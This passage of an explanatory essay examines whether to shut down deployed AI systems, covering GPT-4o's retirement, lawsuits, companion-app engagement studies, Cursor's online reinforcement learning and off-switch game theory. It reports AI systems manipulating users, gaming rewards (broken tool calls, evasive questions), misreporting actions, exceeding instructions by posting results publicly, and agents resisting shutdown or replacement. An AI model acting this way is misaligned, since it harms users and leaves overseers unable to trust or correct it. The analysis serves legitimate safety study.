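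The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because only paying customers could select it by then. If OpenAI counted all users and one in twenty of them paid, 0.1% of users would be 2% of subscribers. The figure is good evidence that most people had moved on, but OpenAI had made GPT-4o harder to use. Subscribers had to look for it among the older models, and OpenAI might still send their more emotional conversations to another model.

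GPT-4o kept running after its retirement, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists who could still use it. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. Software developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, which lets other programs send requests to OpenAI's models.

Even so, people who missed GPT-4o could not find the same model in the API after 17 February, when OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that matched the one in ChatGPT. Wu wrote in August 2026 that the most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024. OpenAI had updated the model in ChatGPT after that, so people who had grown attached to the later version had lost it, although OpenAI still sold a model called GPT-4o.

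### The lawsuits

Several families allege that GPT-4o contributed to the death of a relative. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, sued OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use but began to after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. In June the mother of Alice Carrier, who died by suicide at 24 in July 2025, also sued. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, she alleges that the chatbot validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts and urged her to keep talking to it instead of to the people around her.

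OpenAI already faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding when Carrier's mother filed hers. On 16 October Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more. Complaints from November 2025 allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google presented a competing model. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that GPT-4o had features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency", according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

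OpenAI called Nelson's death heartbreaking and said his conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive situations, with advice from mental health experts.

Plaintiffs choose which messages to quote in a complaint, from what may be thousands, and it is hard to show that a chatbot caused a death. But the sycophantic update was in use for less than a week in April 2025, while the last advice in the Nelson complaint dates from 31 May and the Carrier complaint covers about eighteen months. If these allegations are right, the problem extended beyond the update that OpenAI rolled back.

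In the most recent case, Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that GPT-4o advised their daughter to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and to hide this from her doctors. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI retired the model, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). If any of that advice came after August 2025, it came from a model that OpenAI had already removed once and then decided to restore.

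Lawsuits like these give an operator a financial reason to switch a model off. OpenAI already faced some of them when it announced the retirement, and they may have influenced its decision, but the only reasons it gave were falling use and better replacements.

### What attachment is worth to an operator

A subscriber who is attached to a model is less likely to cancel, and an app that shows advertisements earns more when people stay longer. Long conversations also supply data that companies say they need to improve their systems. An operator that earns money in these ways has a reason to encourage attachment, and would lose more by turning the model off once users are attached.

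Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have an especially direct incentive to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave. Saying goodbye is a small-scale version of the shutdowns discussed so far, because it ends only one session.

The researchers tested six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the companions' replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' criteria, which included making the user feel guilty and ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, is a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it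 gave no manipulative replies.

This audit measured what the apps wrote but could not establish why they wrote it. The companies may have tuned their models to keep users talking, or the models may have learned clingy dialogue from fiction. The Flourish result at least shows that a company can run a companion app without these replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies keep people chatting. The 1,161 adults in their final sample each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, with the neutral reply slightly changed, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

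| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards (mean) | Effect size (d) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | – | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 1.31 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 0.61 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 0.67 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 0.53 | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 0.43 | 70 |

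The effect size d is the difference from the neutral goodbye in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. All five manipulative replies made people stay longer. The hint of something more to say worked best by far. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues report up to a 14-fold increase in engagement, though their average message counts give a ratio of nearly 16.

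Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the chatbot.

Operators have a reason to avoid the neediest and most forceful replies, because people who read them were much more inclined to quit (last column of the table). But the hint was the most effective reply, and it didn't make people significantly more inclined to quit, so a company that tracked only time spent and cancellations would keep using it. The extra time was short, however, and the participants were paid volunteers using the chatbot for the first time, so the experiments can't show how much these tactics add to an attachment that has lasted for months.

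The study covered companion apps, so it is not evidence that GPT-4o replied to goodbyes in this way. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o twice even though many users loved it, which counts against the simple theory that a company will always keep its most engaging model running.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because old models are expensive to keep. Chips that hold one model ready for a small number of users are not available for a more popular one. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out that staff also have to test each model, monitor its safety and answer questions about it. OpenAI also wanted to keep its customers more than it wanted to keep the model, and it moved existing conversations to newer models automatically. An operator can turn off one model without losing much if most of its users will accept another. It would lose far more by turning off the whole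 service, so the retirement of GPT-4o is weak evidence that OpenAI would find that easy.

### Keeping the weights after retirement

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic responded to similar problems by promising to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed, but did not promise to act on them.

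Anthropic gave four reasons to think that retiring a model has downsides. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers lose the chance to study older models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make such behaviour less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-4o discussed only the downsides for users.

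Storing the weights would not have helped the #keep4o campaigners much, because users can't talk to a model that is only in storage. Anthropic still retires models, and says that the cost and complexity of offering them to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* questioned this, pointing out that OpenAI offers something like a hundred models through its API. Anthropic's claim can still be true if OpenAI has more computing capacity or is more willing to pay for it.

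An operator that has kept a model's weights should be more willing to switch the model off on weak evidence, since a mistake would only make it unavailable for a time. But Anthropic's promise to keep weights covers all publicly released models, with no exception for one that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic would have to guard that model's weights against theft for as long as the company lasted, although deleting them might be safer.

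Anthropic has since gone further with one model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it. In a retirement interview, Anthropic asked the model for its preferences, and the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic therefore also gave it a newsletter, and staff review each post before it goes out. The company has not committed to keeping any other retired model available to the public.

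## OpenAI and Cursor: the claim that systems improve by staying in use

Developers' main technical argument for keeping an AI system running is that it improves through use. No test team can anticipate everything millions of people will ask or how they will react to the answers, so some faults only show up once the public has the system. An operator that turns it off stops learning about those faults, and the next version may arrive later and with more of them. If so, shutting down a system for safety can make a later one less safe. OpenAI has made a version of this argument for years about the gradual release of its models. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, goes further and retrains models on its users' reactions several times a day.

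### OpenAI's case for learning from release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model because it feared people would use it maliciously. It released larger and larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November. GPT-2 could do very little by current standards.

OpenAI looked back on this caution in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers could then learn little about it from earlier systems, and the best they could do was practise by treating weak systems more cautiously than seemed necessary. By 2025 OpenAI expected a series of systems, each more useful than the last. It argued that developers could learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and that "deployment aids rather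 than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

The strongest version of the argument concerns safety as well as data. Suppose a developer keeps three generations of a model private and releases only the fourth. Schools, banks, criminals and regulators all meet four generations of new abilities at once, and the developer has no record of how people misuse such a system. If it had released each generation in turn, the surprises would have been spread over several years, and the first would have come from the weakest model, which could do the least damage.

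This only works if the lessons carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI acknowledged that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also accepted that a future model's risks might be unacceptable despite its benefits. In that case, it might offer the model only to trusted users, or keep the model private and release things the model had made.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. GPT-2 gives his complaint some support, because releasing a small version, watching what happens and then releasing a larger one is also a way of learning from deployment. The cautious approach of 2019 and the approach OpenAI defended in 2025 differ mainly in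 who bears the burden of proof. The same disagreement arises over shutdowns, because an operator that waits for incontrovertible evidence before turning a model off will usually act after the harm has happened.

OpenAI's more recent statements give stopping a larger role. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Employees saw it do things that OpenAI's tests had not anticipated. In one case they told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it also published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that can pause a session and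 alert the user.

OpenAI concluded that the episode had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", and it listed the ability to pause or roll back a model as part of that method. The conclusion seems fair, but the episode supports a narrower claim than the one about public release. A limited group of employees found these faults under close monitoring, and OpenAI did much of the repair while those employees could not use the model.

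The company has also become slower to release its models in full. Before it released Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said that the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions would go first to a group of testers. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company was pacing its releases and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI still argues, in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), that nobody can test a model exhaustively, so developers also need to watch how it behaves during training and deployment.

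### How Cursor retrains a model on its users' reactions

In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how Cursor updates Tab, its code-completion model, far more often than the usual interval of weeks or months.

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The model predicts what the programmer will do next, and if its confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or reject it by typing something else. Cursor's software records the reaction and converts it into a number called the reward.

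Jain gives a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If q is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q), which simplifies to q − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model gets the highest reward by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and depends, for instance, on the length of the suggestion.

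The next step is to change the weights. Write θ for the weights, s for the state of the programmer's code, a for the model's action (a particular suggestion, or none), π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the model takes that action, and R(s, a) for the reward. The change in the weights that raises the average reward J most steeply is

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make an action more likely. Because it is multiplied by the reward, an accepted suggestion moves the weights towards making such suggestions again, and a rejected one moves them away. The E is an average over many requests.

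Cursor then gives the updated model to users, collects their reactions and repeats the process. It needs new data each time because the formula requires an average over the current model's actions, and the old reactions were to a slightly different model. When Jain wrote, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took an hour and a half to two hours.

Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose programmers used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions. They would now see 79 and accept 32% of them, which is again about 25, and the number they reject would fall from 75 to about 54. Programmers probably got about the same amount of useful code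 with fewer interruptions, which is a modest improvement.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its agent model, which edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The software collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions and turns the users' reactions into rewards. Engineers use these rewards to update the model's weights, then test that the new version has not become significantly worse at anything. If it passes, they release it to users. They sometimes release several new versions in one day.

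In a comparison with users of Composer 1.5, the changes were small. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor produced all of these figures itself and has a product to sell, but if it had invented them, it would probably have chosen more impressive ones.

Composer resembles the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's imaginary CodeBot, whose refusals wore away as programmers rejected them. But Cursor freezes and tests each version of Composer before releasing it, so it can go back to a recent version if something goes wrong. The tests can still miss problems they don't measure, and if they compare each version only with the one before, they can miss a slow decline.

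### When the model learns the wrong thing

Training on reactions can also teach a model to earn rewards without doing what users want. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases. In one, Composer often had to use tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first threw out any record in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model could therefore avoid a bad reward by deliberately making a broken call, and training made it more likely to do so on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

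The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile for the model to stop asking and start editing. Its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor's engineers had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

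Jackson and colleagues see an advantage in having real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work notice when the model is no use to them. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. That is true, but a reward based on users' reactions can fail to capture what they want. OpenAI's users gave good ratings to a version of GPT-4o that flattered them. In the case of the questions, Cursor's faulty reward was also built from users' reactions, and the company's monitoring caught the problem.

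Code is also a relatively favourable case, because a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion often finds out within the hour, when the program fails, and deletes it. Someone who takes bad advice about a marriage may not find out for years, and may never connect the result with the chatbot. So the evidence from Cursor is fairly good for products whose users can check the work, but much weaker for companions and advisers.

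Microsoft had a far worse experience with Tay, a chatbot it put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was supposed to get better at conversation by talking to people. Some of them set out to make it offensive, and within hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologised, blaming a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked. Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because users could also tell Tay to repeat their words.

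Tay is a poor guide to what will happen to Composer, because Cursor's customers want working code and have little reason to sabotage the model, and Cursor tests each version before release. But Tay does show how quickly a company can stop learning much from keeping a system in use. Microsoft learned of Tay's weakness in less than a day of public use. Another week would have produced thousands more offensive posts and taught Microsoft very little, since it already knew what it had to fix.

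### What a shutdown would actually interrupt

People who say a system improves through use may mean the records it has already produced, reactions to the version now running, or rare failures that appear only in very large numbers of conversations. A shutdown affects each of these differently.

A developer still has its stored records when a system is suspended. OpenAI uses conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off in the settings, and it excludes business customers by default. Consumer terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025 let Claude users choose whether to allow training on their chats. Anthropic keeps the chats for up to five years if the user agrees, and otherwise normally deletes them within 30 days. A developer with five years of records can keep training and testing during a suspension no longer than those seen so far.

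A recent paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, shows how much a developer can learn from such records about a model that no user has yet tried. They took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply from each, had a newer model write a replacement, and looked for bad behaviour in the new replies. They used the conversations to test models, not to train them, but developers can use what they find in later training.

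OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had all allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers removed details that could identify them. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking was released, the researchers recorded predictions about 20 kinds of bad behaviour, which they later compared with what happened. They also made predictions after the fact for earlier models. Across all of these, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold.

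The replays would also have revealed the one new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers found in the ChatGPT conversations over this period, without anyone having to anticipate it and write a test for it. GPT-5.1 had sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while telling the user that it was searching. Models also could not easily tell the replays from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, whereas it recognised conventional tests almost every time. Replays would therefore be more likely than conventional tests to expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

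Agents are harder to replay because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI's researchers had another language model imitate the agent's tools. When it had enough information about the original session, including a copy of the code at the time, a model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. The researchers used 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees to estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company.

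Old conversations lose some of their value. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection two to three years old, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. OpenAI found that the predictions were worst where people's use had changed most, especially in technical work and work with agents. A suspension of a few weeks would therefore do little harm to this kind of research, but a developer that stopped for three years would be studying conversations that no longer closely match how people use AI.

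Reactions to the current version are different, because they stop as soon as the model is turned off. A stored record of how a programmer responded to last month's suggestion can't show whether she would have accepted the one today's model would make instead. Jackson and colleagues want real users because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Paid testers could supply some live reactions, but each one is so noisy that Cursor needs very large batches to make any progress.

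These reactions also go out of date almost at once, so an operator can't build up a stock that it would lose by stopping. If Cursor turned Composer off for a day, it would lose the time needed for four or five updates, but it could collect a full set of new reactions within hours of turning the model back on.

Jackson and colleagues say that developers train coding models primarily in simulated environments, so live use is not the main source of the model's ability either. For Composer 2.5, one of its later models, Cursor used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for Composer 2. In one type of task, which involves no customers, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rewrite it until the program's tests pass. The model found ways to cheat on these tasks too, so gaming the reward is not unique to live use. But a company that can generate this many tasks can do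 a lot of training while its product is off.

### How many conversations it takes to find a rare failure

The strongest technical reason for wanting millions of users is that they reveal failures too rare to find in a trial. The number of conversations needed to reveal such a failure follows from simple probability.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of conversations, and each conversation is independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that chance must be 0.05, so pn must equal the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The developer therefore needs about 3/p conversations.

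For a one-in-a-million failure, n is three million conversations, which a service that handles 100 million a day reaches in about 43 minutes. For a one-in-a-billion failure, n is three billion, which takes about 30 days. Since n is 3/p in both cases, the service should expect about three failures in either period.

| Conversations a day | Time to see a one-in-a-million failure | Time to see a one-in-a-billion failure |
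|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 days | 82 years |
| 1 million | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100 million | 43 minutes | 30 days |

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's replays. The researchers say that their method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. They also say that a failure that occurs once in ten million messages is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million, and the formula gives a chance of about 10%. But replays have a major advantage over public use because nobody receives the answers, so the failures they reveal don't affect users.

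People harmed by a deployed system's failures have usually not agreed to help test it. If an agent deletes the wrong records or a chatbot encourages a violent plan, the victim may never have used the product at all. The developer learns from the failure, and later users get a safer model. A paid tester knows that the system may be faulty and is not relying on its answers.

These failures also won't affect everyone equally. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from someone taking a certain combination of medicines, and the model gives these people dangerous advice once in every hundred conversations. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so a developer that waits for the failure to appear in use needs about three million conversations, and all three expected failures affect people taking that combination. A pharmacist who thought to test it would need only about 300 conversations.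 A large volume of conversations is most useful for finding failures that no expert would have thought of, and relying on it to find the others is wasteful and rather cruel.

The expected number of failures before discovery is the same in a small trial as in a large service, because the trial takes longer to reach it. But the trial produces fewer failures while engineers work on a fix. If they need three days to understand and fix a one-in-a-million failure, a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce another 300 failures in that time, while a trial with one million a day will produce three. This is a good reason to start small, even when the developer is certain to release the model eventually, and to stop the service as soon as someone recognises the fault.

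All of this assumes that someone recognises the failure. The developer learns nothing from a failure in a private conversation unless the user complains or a monitor detects it. If the developer notices only one failure in ten, it needs 30/p conversations for the same 95% chance, and should expect about thirty failures instead of three. Better monitoring, unlike adding users, would reduce the number of people harmed before the developer finds the failure.

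Live volume is therefore most useful for finding failures that are rare enough to escape testing but mild enough that a few cases are tolerable. If a failure could kill thousands of people, developers should not wait for it to happen in use and have to rely on deliberate attacks on the model and other tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI likewise describes its replays as a complement to such tests.

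### Delay against irreversible harm

The obvious reply to the argument from learning is that a suspended model can be restarted, and the operator can learn most of what it missed then, but some harms can't be undone. An operator that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can stop it and still decide later to run it. If the operator keeps it running, it may lose the chance to prevent an irreversible harm. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value.

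OpenAI quickly closed its internal model's public post, but others in the same competition had already read it and used the method in their entries. That did no harm, but a working cyberattack would have spread just as easily.

The value of the option depends on what the operator can find out while the model is off. Suppose a service is worth $10 million a day to its users and operator combined, and investigating a suspected fault would take 11 days, so the suspension would cost $110 million. Suppose also that if the model stayed on, there would be a 1% chance of the fault causing $20 billion of permanent damage, an expected loss of $200 million. If the investigation is certain to find and fix the fault, the operator should stop the model. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, the suspension prevents $100 million of expected damage, slightly less than it costs. If the operator learns nothing,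 it restarts the same model with the same risk, having spent $110 million only to delay any damage.

So option value does not justify every suspension. It is a stronger reason to suspend a system when the operator already has the evidence it needs, in stored conversations or in a fault that engineers can reproduce. Anthropic had such evidence in June 2026, when it trained a new classifier against a known jailbreak while Fable 5 was unavailable. OpenAI also did when it tested its new safeguards by replaying incidents from before the pause. In the replays, the safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

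Option value is a weaker reason to wait when the concern is an unknown, one-in-a-billion failure. If the failure doesn't appear in the records, waiting won't reveal it, and the operator eventually has to restart the model or give up on it. But the operator can restart it with fewer users and closer monitoring, as OpenAI did.

When a deployed system is shut down, the operator loses revenue and users lose its help, and some of the users' losses are irreversible. A patient who would have gone to hospital because a chatbot recognised her symptoms does not benefit from its return a month later. The defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 could not get that time back. A fair comparison has to count these losses as well as the harms that a shutdown prevents. Both are difficult to see because the people a model would have helped or hurt won't know it.

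If one company suspends its model and its customers go to a competitor whose model has the same fault, the suspension protects hardly anyone. If the competitor is less careful, it may even increase the total harm. This is a good argument against suspension when the fault is common to all models, but not when it is in one company's product, as with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, because switching to a competitor then protects customers.

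Companies also worry that a rival will use a suspension to get ahead. At five hours a cycle, Cursor would miss about fifty updates to Composer during an 11-day suspension. That delay seems survivable, because the whole comparison that Cursor published showed improvements of only two or three per cent in how users responded to the model's work. Losing customers could do more lasting damage, since people who move to another editor may not come back, and their reactions will then improve the other company's model.

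OpenAI has accepted a delay of this length at least once. Its September halt to training and evaluating its most capable models lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a November 2026 report from a Chinese technology news site. OpenAI stopped that work although no rule required its competitors to do the same. But these models were still in development and had no paying customers to lose, so the halt is only weak evidence that OpenAI would suspend a popular product for as long.

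## The off-switch game: when would a machine let itself be switched off?

Operators have their own reasons for keeping a system running, but a capable agent might also act to stay on, whatever its operator wanted. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this worry: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to buy coffee could disable its off switch without any fear of death, just because it had worked out that the coffee won't arrive if someone switches it off.

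The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in his instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as staying on or acquiring money, help with a wide range of final goals, so agents with different goals may all pursue them. The argument concerns an idealised agent that picks whichever action has the best expected result. Such an agent "prefers" something only in the sense that it would choose it.

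### Acting, stopping or asking

Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and a fourth colleague looked for a kind of agent to which the coffee argument would not apply. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a robot that has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the action's value to the human, U, but it is unsure what U is.

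In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells Russell's example of a robot, Rob, that might book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all values being equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she would approve are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob does better by giving Alice the chance to stop it.

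If the human always decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops the robot when U is negative. Waiting therefore produces U or 0, whichever is larger, and its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

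The robot in this game leaves the switch alone because it can learn something about U from the human's decision, not because it has any built-in respect for orders. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from the decision, and waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

### How learning removes the reason to wait

Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Acting at once is worth 1. Waiting is worth Φ(1/σ) + σφ(1/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

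| Standard deviation of U | Chance that U is negative | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once | Gain if waiting costs 0.05 | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.396 | 0.396 | 0.346 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 1.083 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.004 | 0.004 | −0.046 | 0.4% |

All three robots expect the action to be equally good, but the surest one gains almost nothing by asking. If waiting lowers the payoff by 0.05, perhaps because it delays the work, that robot no longer defers. In the last column, waiting has no penalty and the human makes the wrong choice equally often whatever is at stake. The robot with a standard deviation of 2 would ask someone who was wrong 20% of the time, while the one with a standard deviation of 0.5 would not ask someone who was wrong only 1% of the time.

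If deferring reduces utility by 0.05, the robot stops deferring once the standard deviation of its belief about U falls below about 0.85. This doesn't take much data. Suppose the standard deviation starts at 2, and each user reaction gives the robot a reading of U with a random error whose standard deviation is also 2. After n readings, the variance of its belief is 4/(n + 1). If the readings average 1, the robot still waits after four of them but acts without asking after five.

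This complicates the case for leaving a system on so that it can learn, because the interaction data that improve such a robot's judgment of what people want also remove its reason to let them stop it. Cursor's and OpenAI's products do not use this calculation to decide whether to obey, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The result is therefore a warning about one way of building agents, and is little help in predicting what Composer would do.

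The loss of deference matters if the robot's beliefs are wrong. If they are accurate, the most confident robot saves 0.05 by not asking and gives up only 0.004. But if U is really −10, the robot has no reason to preserve an off switch that is worth 10 to the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes override people. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also considered making a robot less certain than its evidence justifies, which strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfect decision-makers, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch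 Game* (2017) cautions that the normal distribution is typically unrealistic, so the figures in the table are only illustrative.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think there is a more serious problem than a small loss from waiting, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain robot has reason to defer while people know something it doesn't, but it has even more reason to find out what they know. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer needs their judgement. A robot that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start so that it can finish learning.

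"The Off-Switch Game" (2017) acknowledges part of this. It assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision, and says that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide. In the table's middle row, a robot that could discover U by watching people elsewhere would get 1.083, the same as if it waited for the human, without the delay or the risk of a human mistake.

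*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and will take advice on it. But nothing people told it about colours would stop it making paperclips, because its designers never made it uncertain about whether to make them.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the example begs the question. If people's true goals are among the possibilities the robot considers, and it learns from good evidence, then it is probably right when it concludes that a shutdown would be bad for people. On this view, the problem is mainly the robot's initial list of possible goals rather than a lack of deference. The reply seems correct, but it gives up much of the purpose of an off switch, which people want mainly in case the designers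 made a mistake, such as leaving the true goals off the list. A more modest reply is that no robot will finish learning for a long time, and designers can keep improving the list in the meantime.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make the off switch ineffective. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot works out a person's goals from her behaviour. A medical example fits Carey's numbers. A robot is choosing a treatment for a patient who may be allergic to a strong drug. The drug is worth 2 if she is not allergic and −50 if she is. A milder treatment is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. Her doctor knows whether she is allergic, but the robot thinks the chances are even. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot scores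 the allergic reaction as 54 instead of −50.

The faulty robot always chooses the strong drug, which it values at either 2 or 54. If the doctor orders it to shut down, it correctly infers that the patient is allergic. This strengthens its preference for the drug, which it now values at 54, compared with 0 for shutting down. The error and the allergy coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. That is more than the robot can add in all the other cases together, so people would be better off without it.

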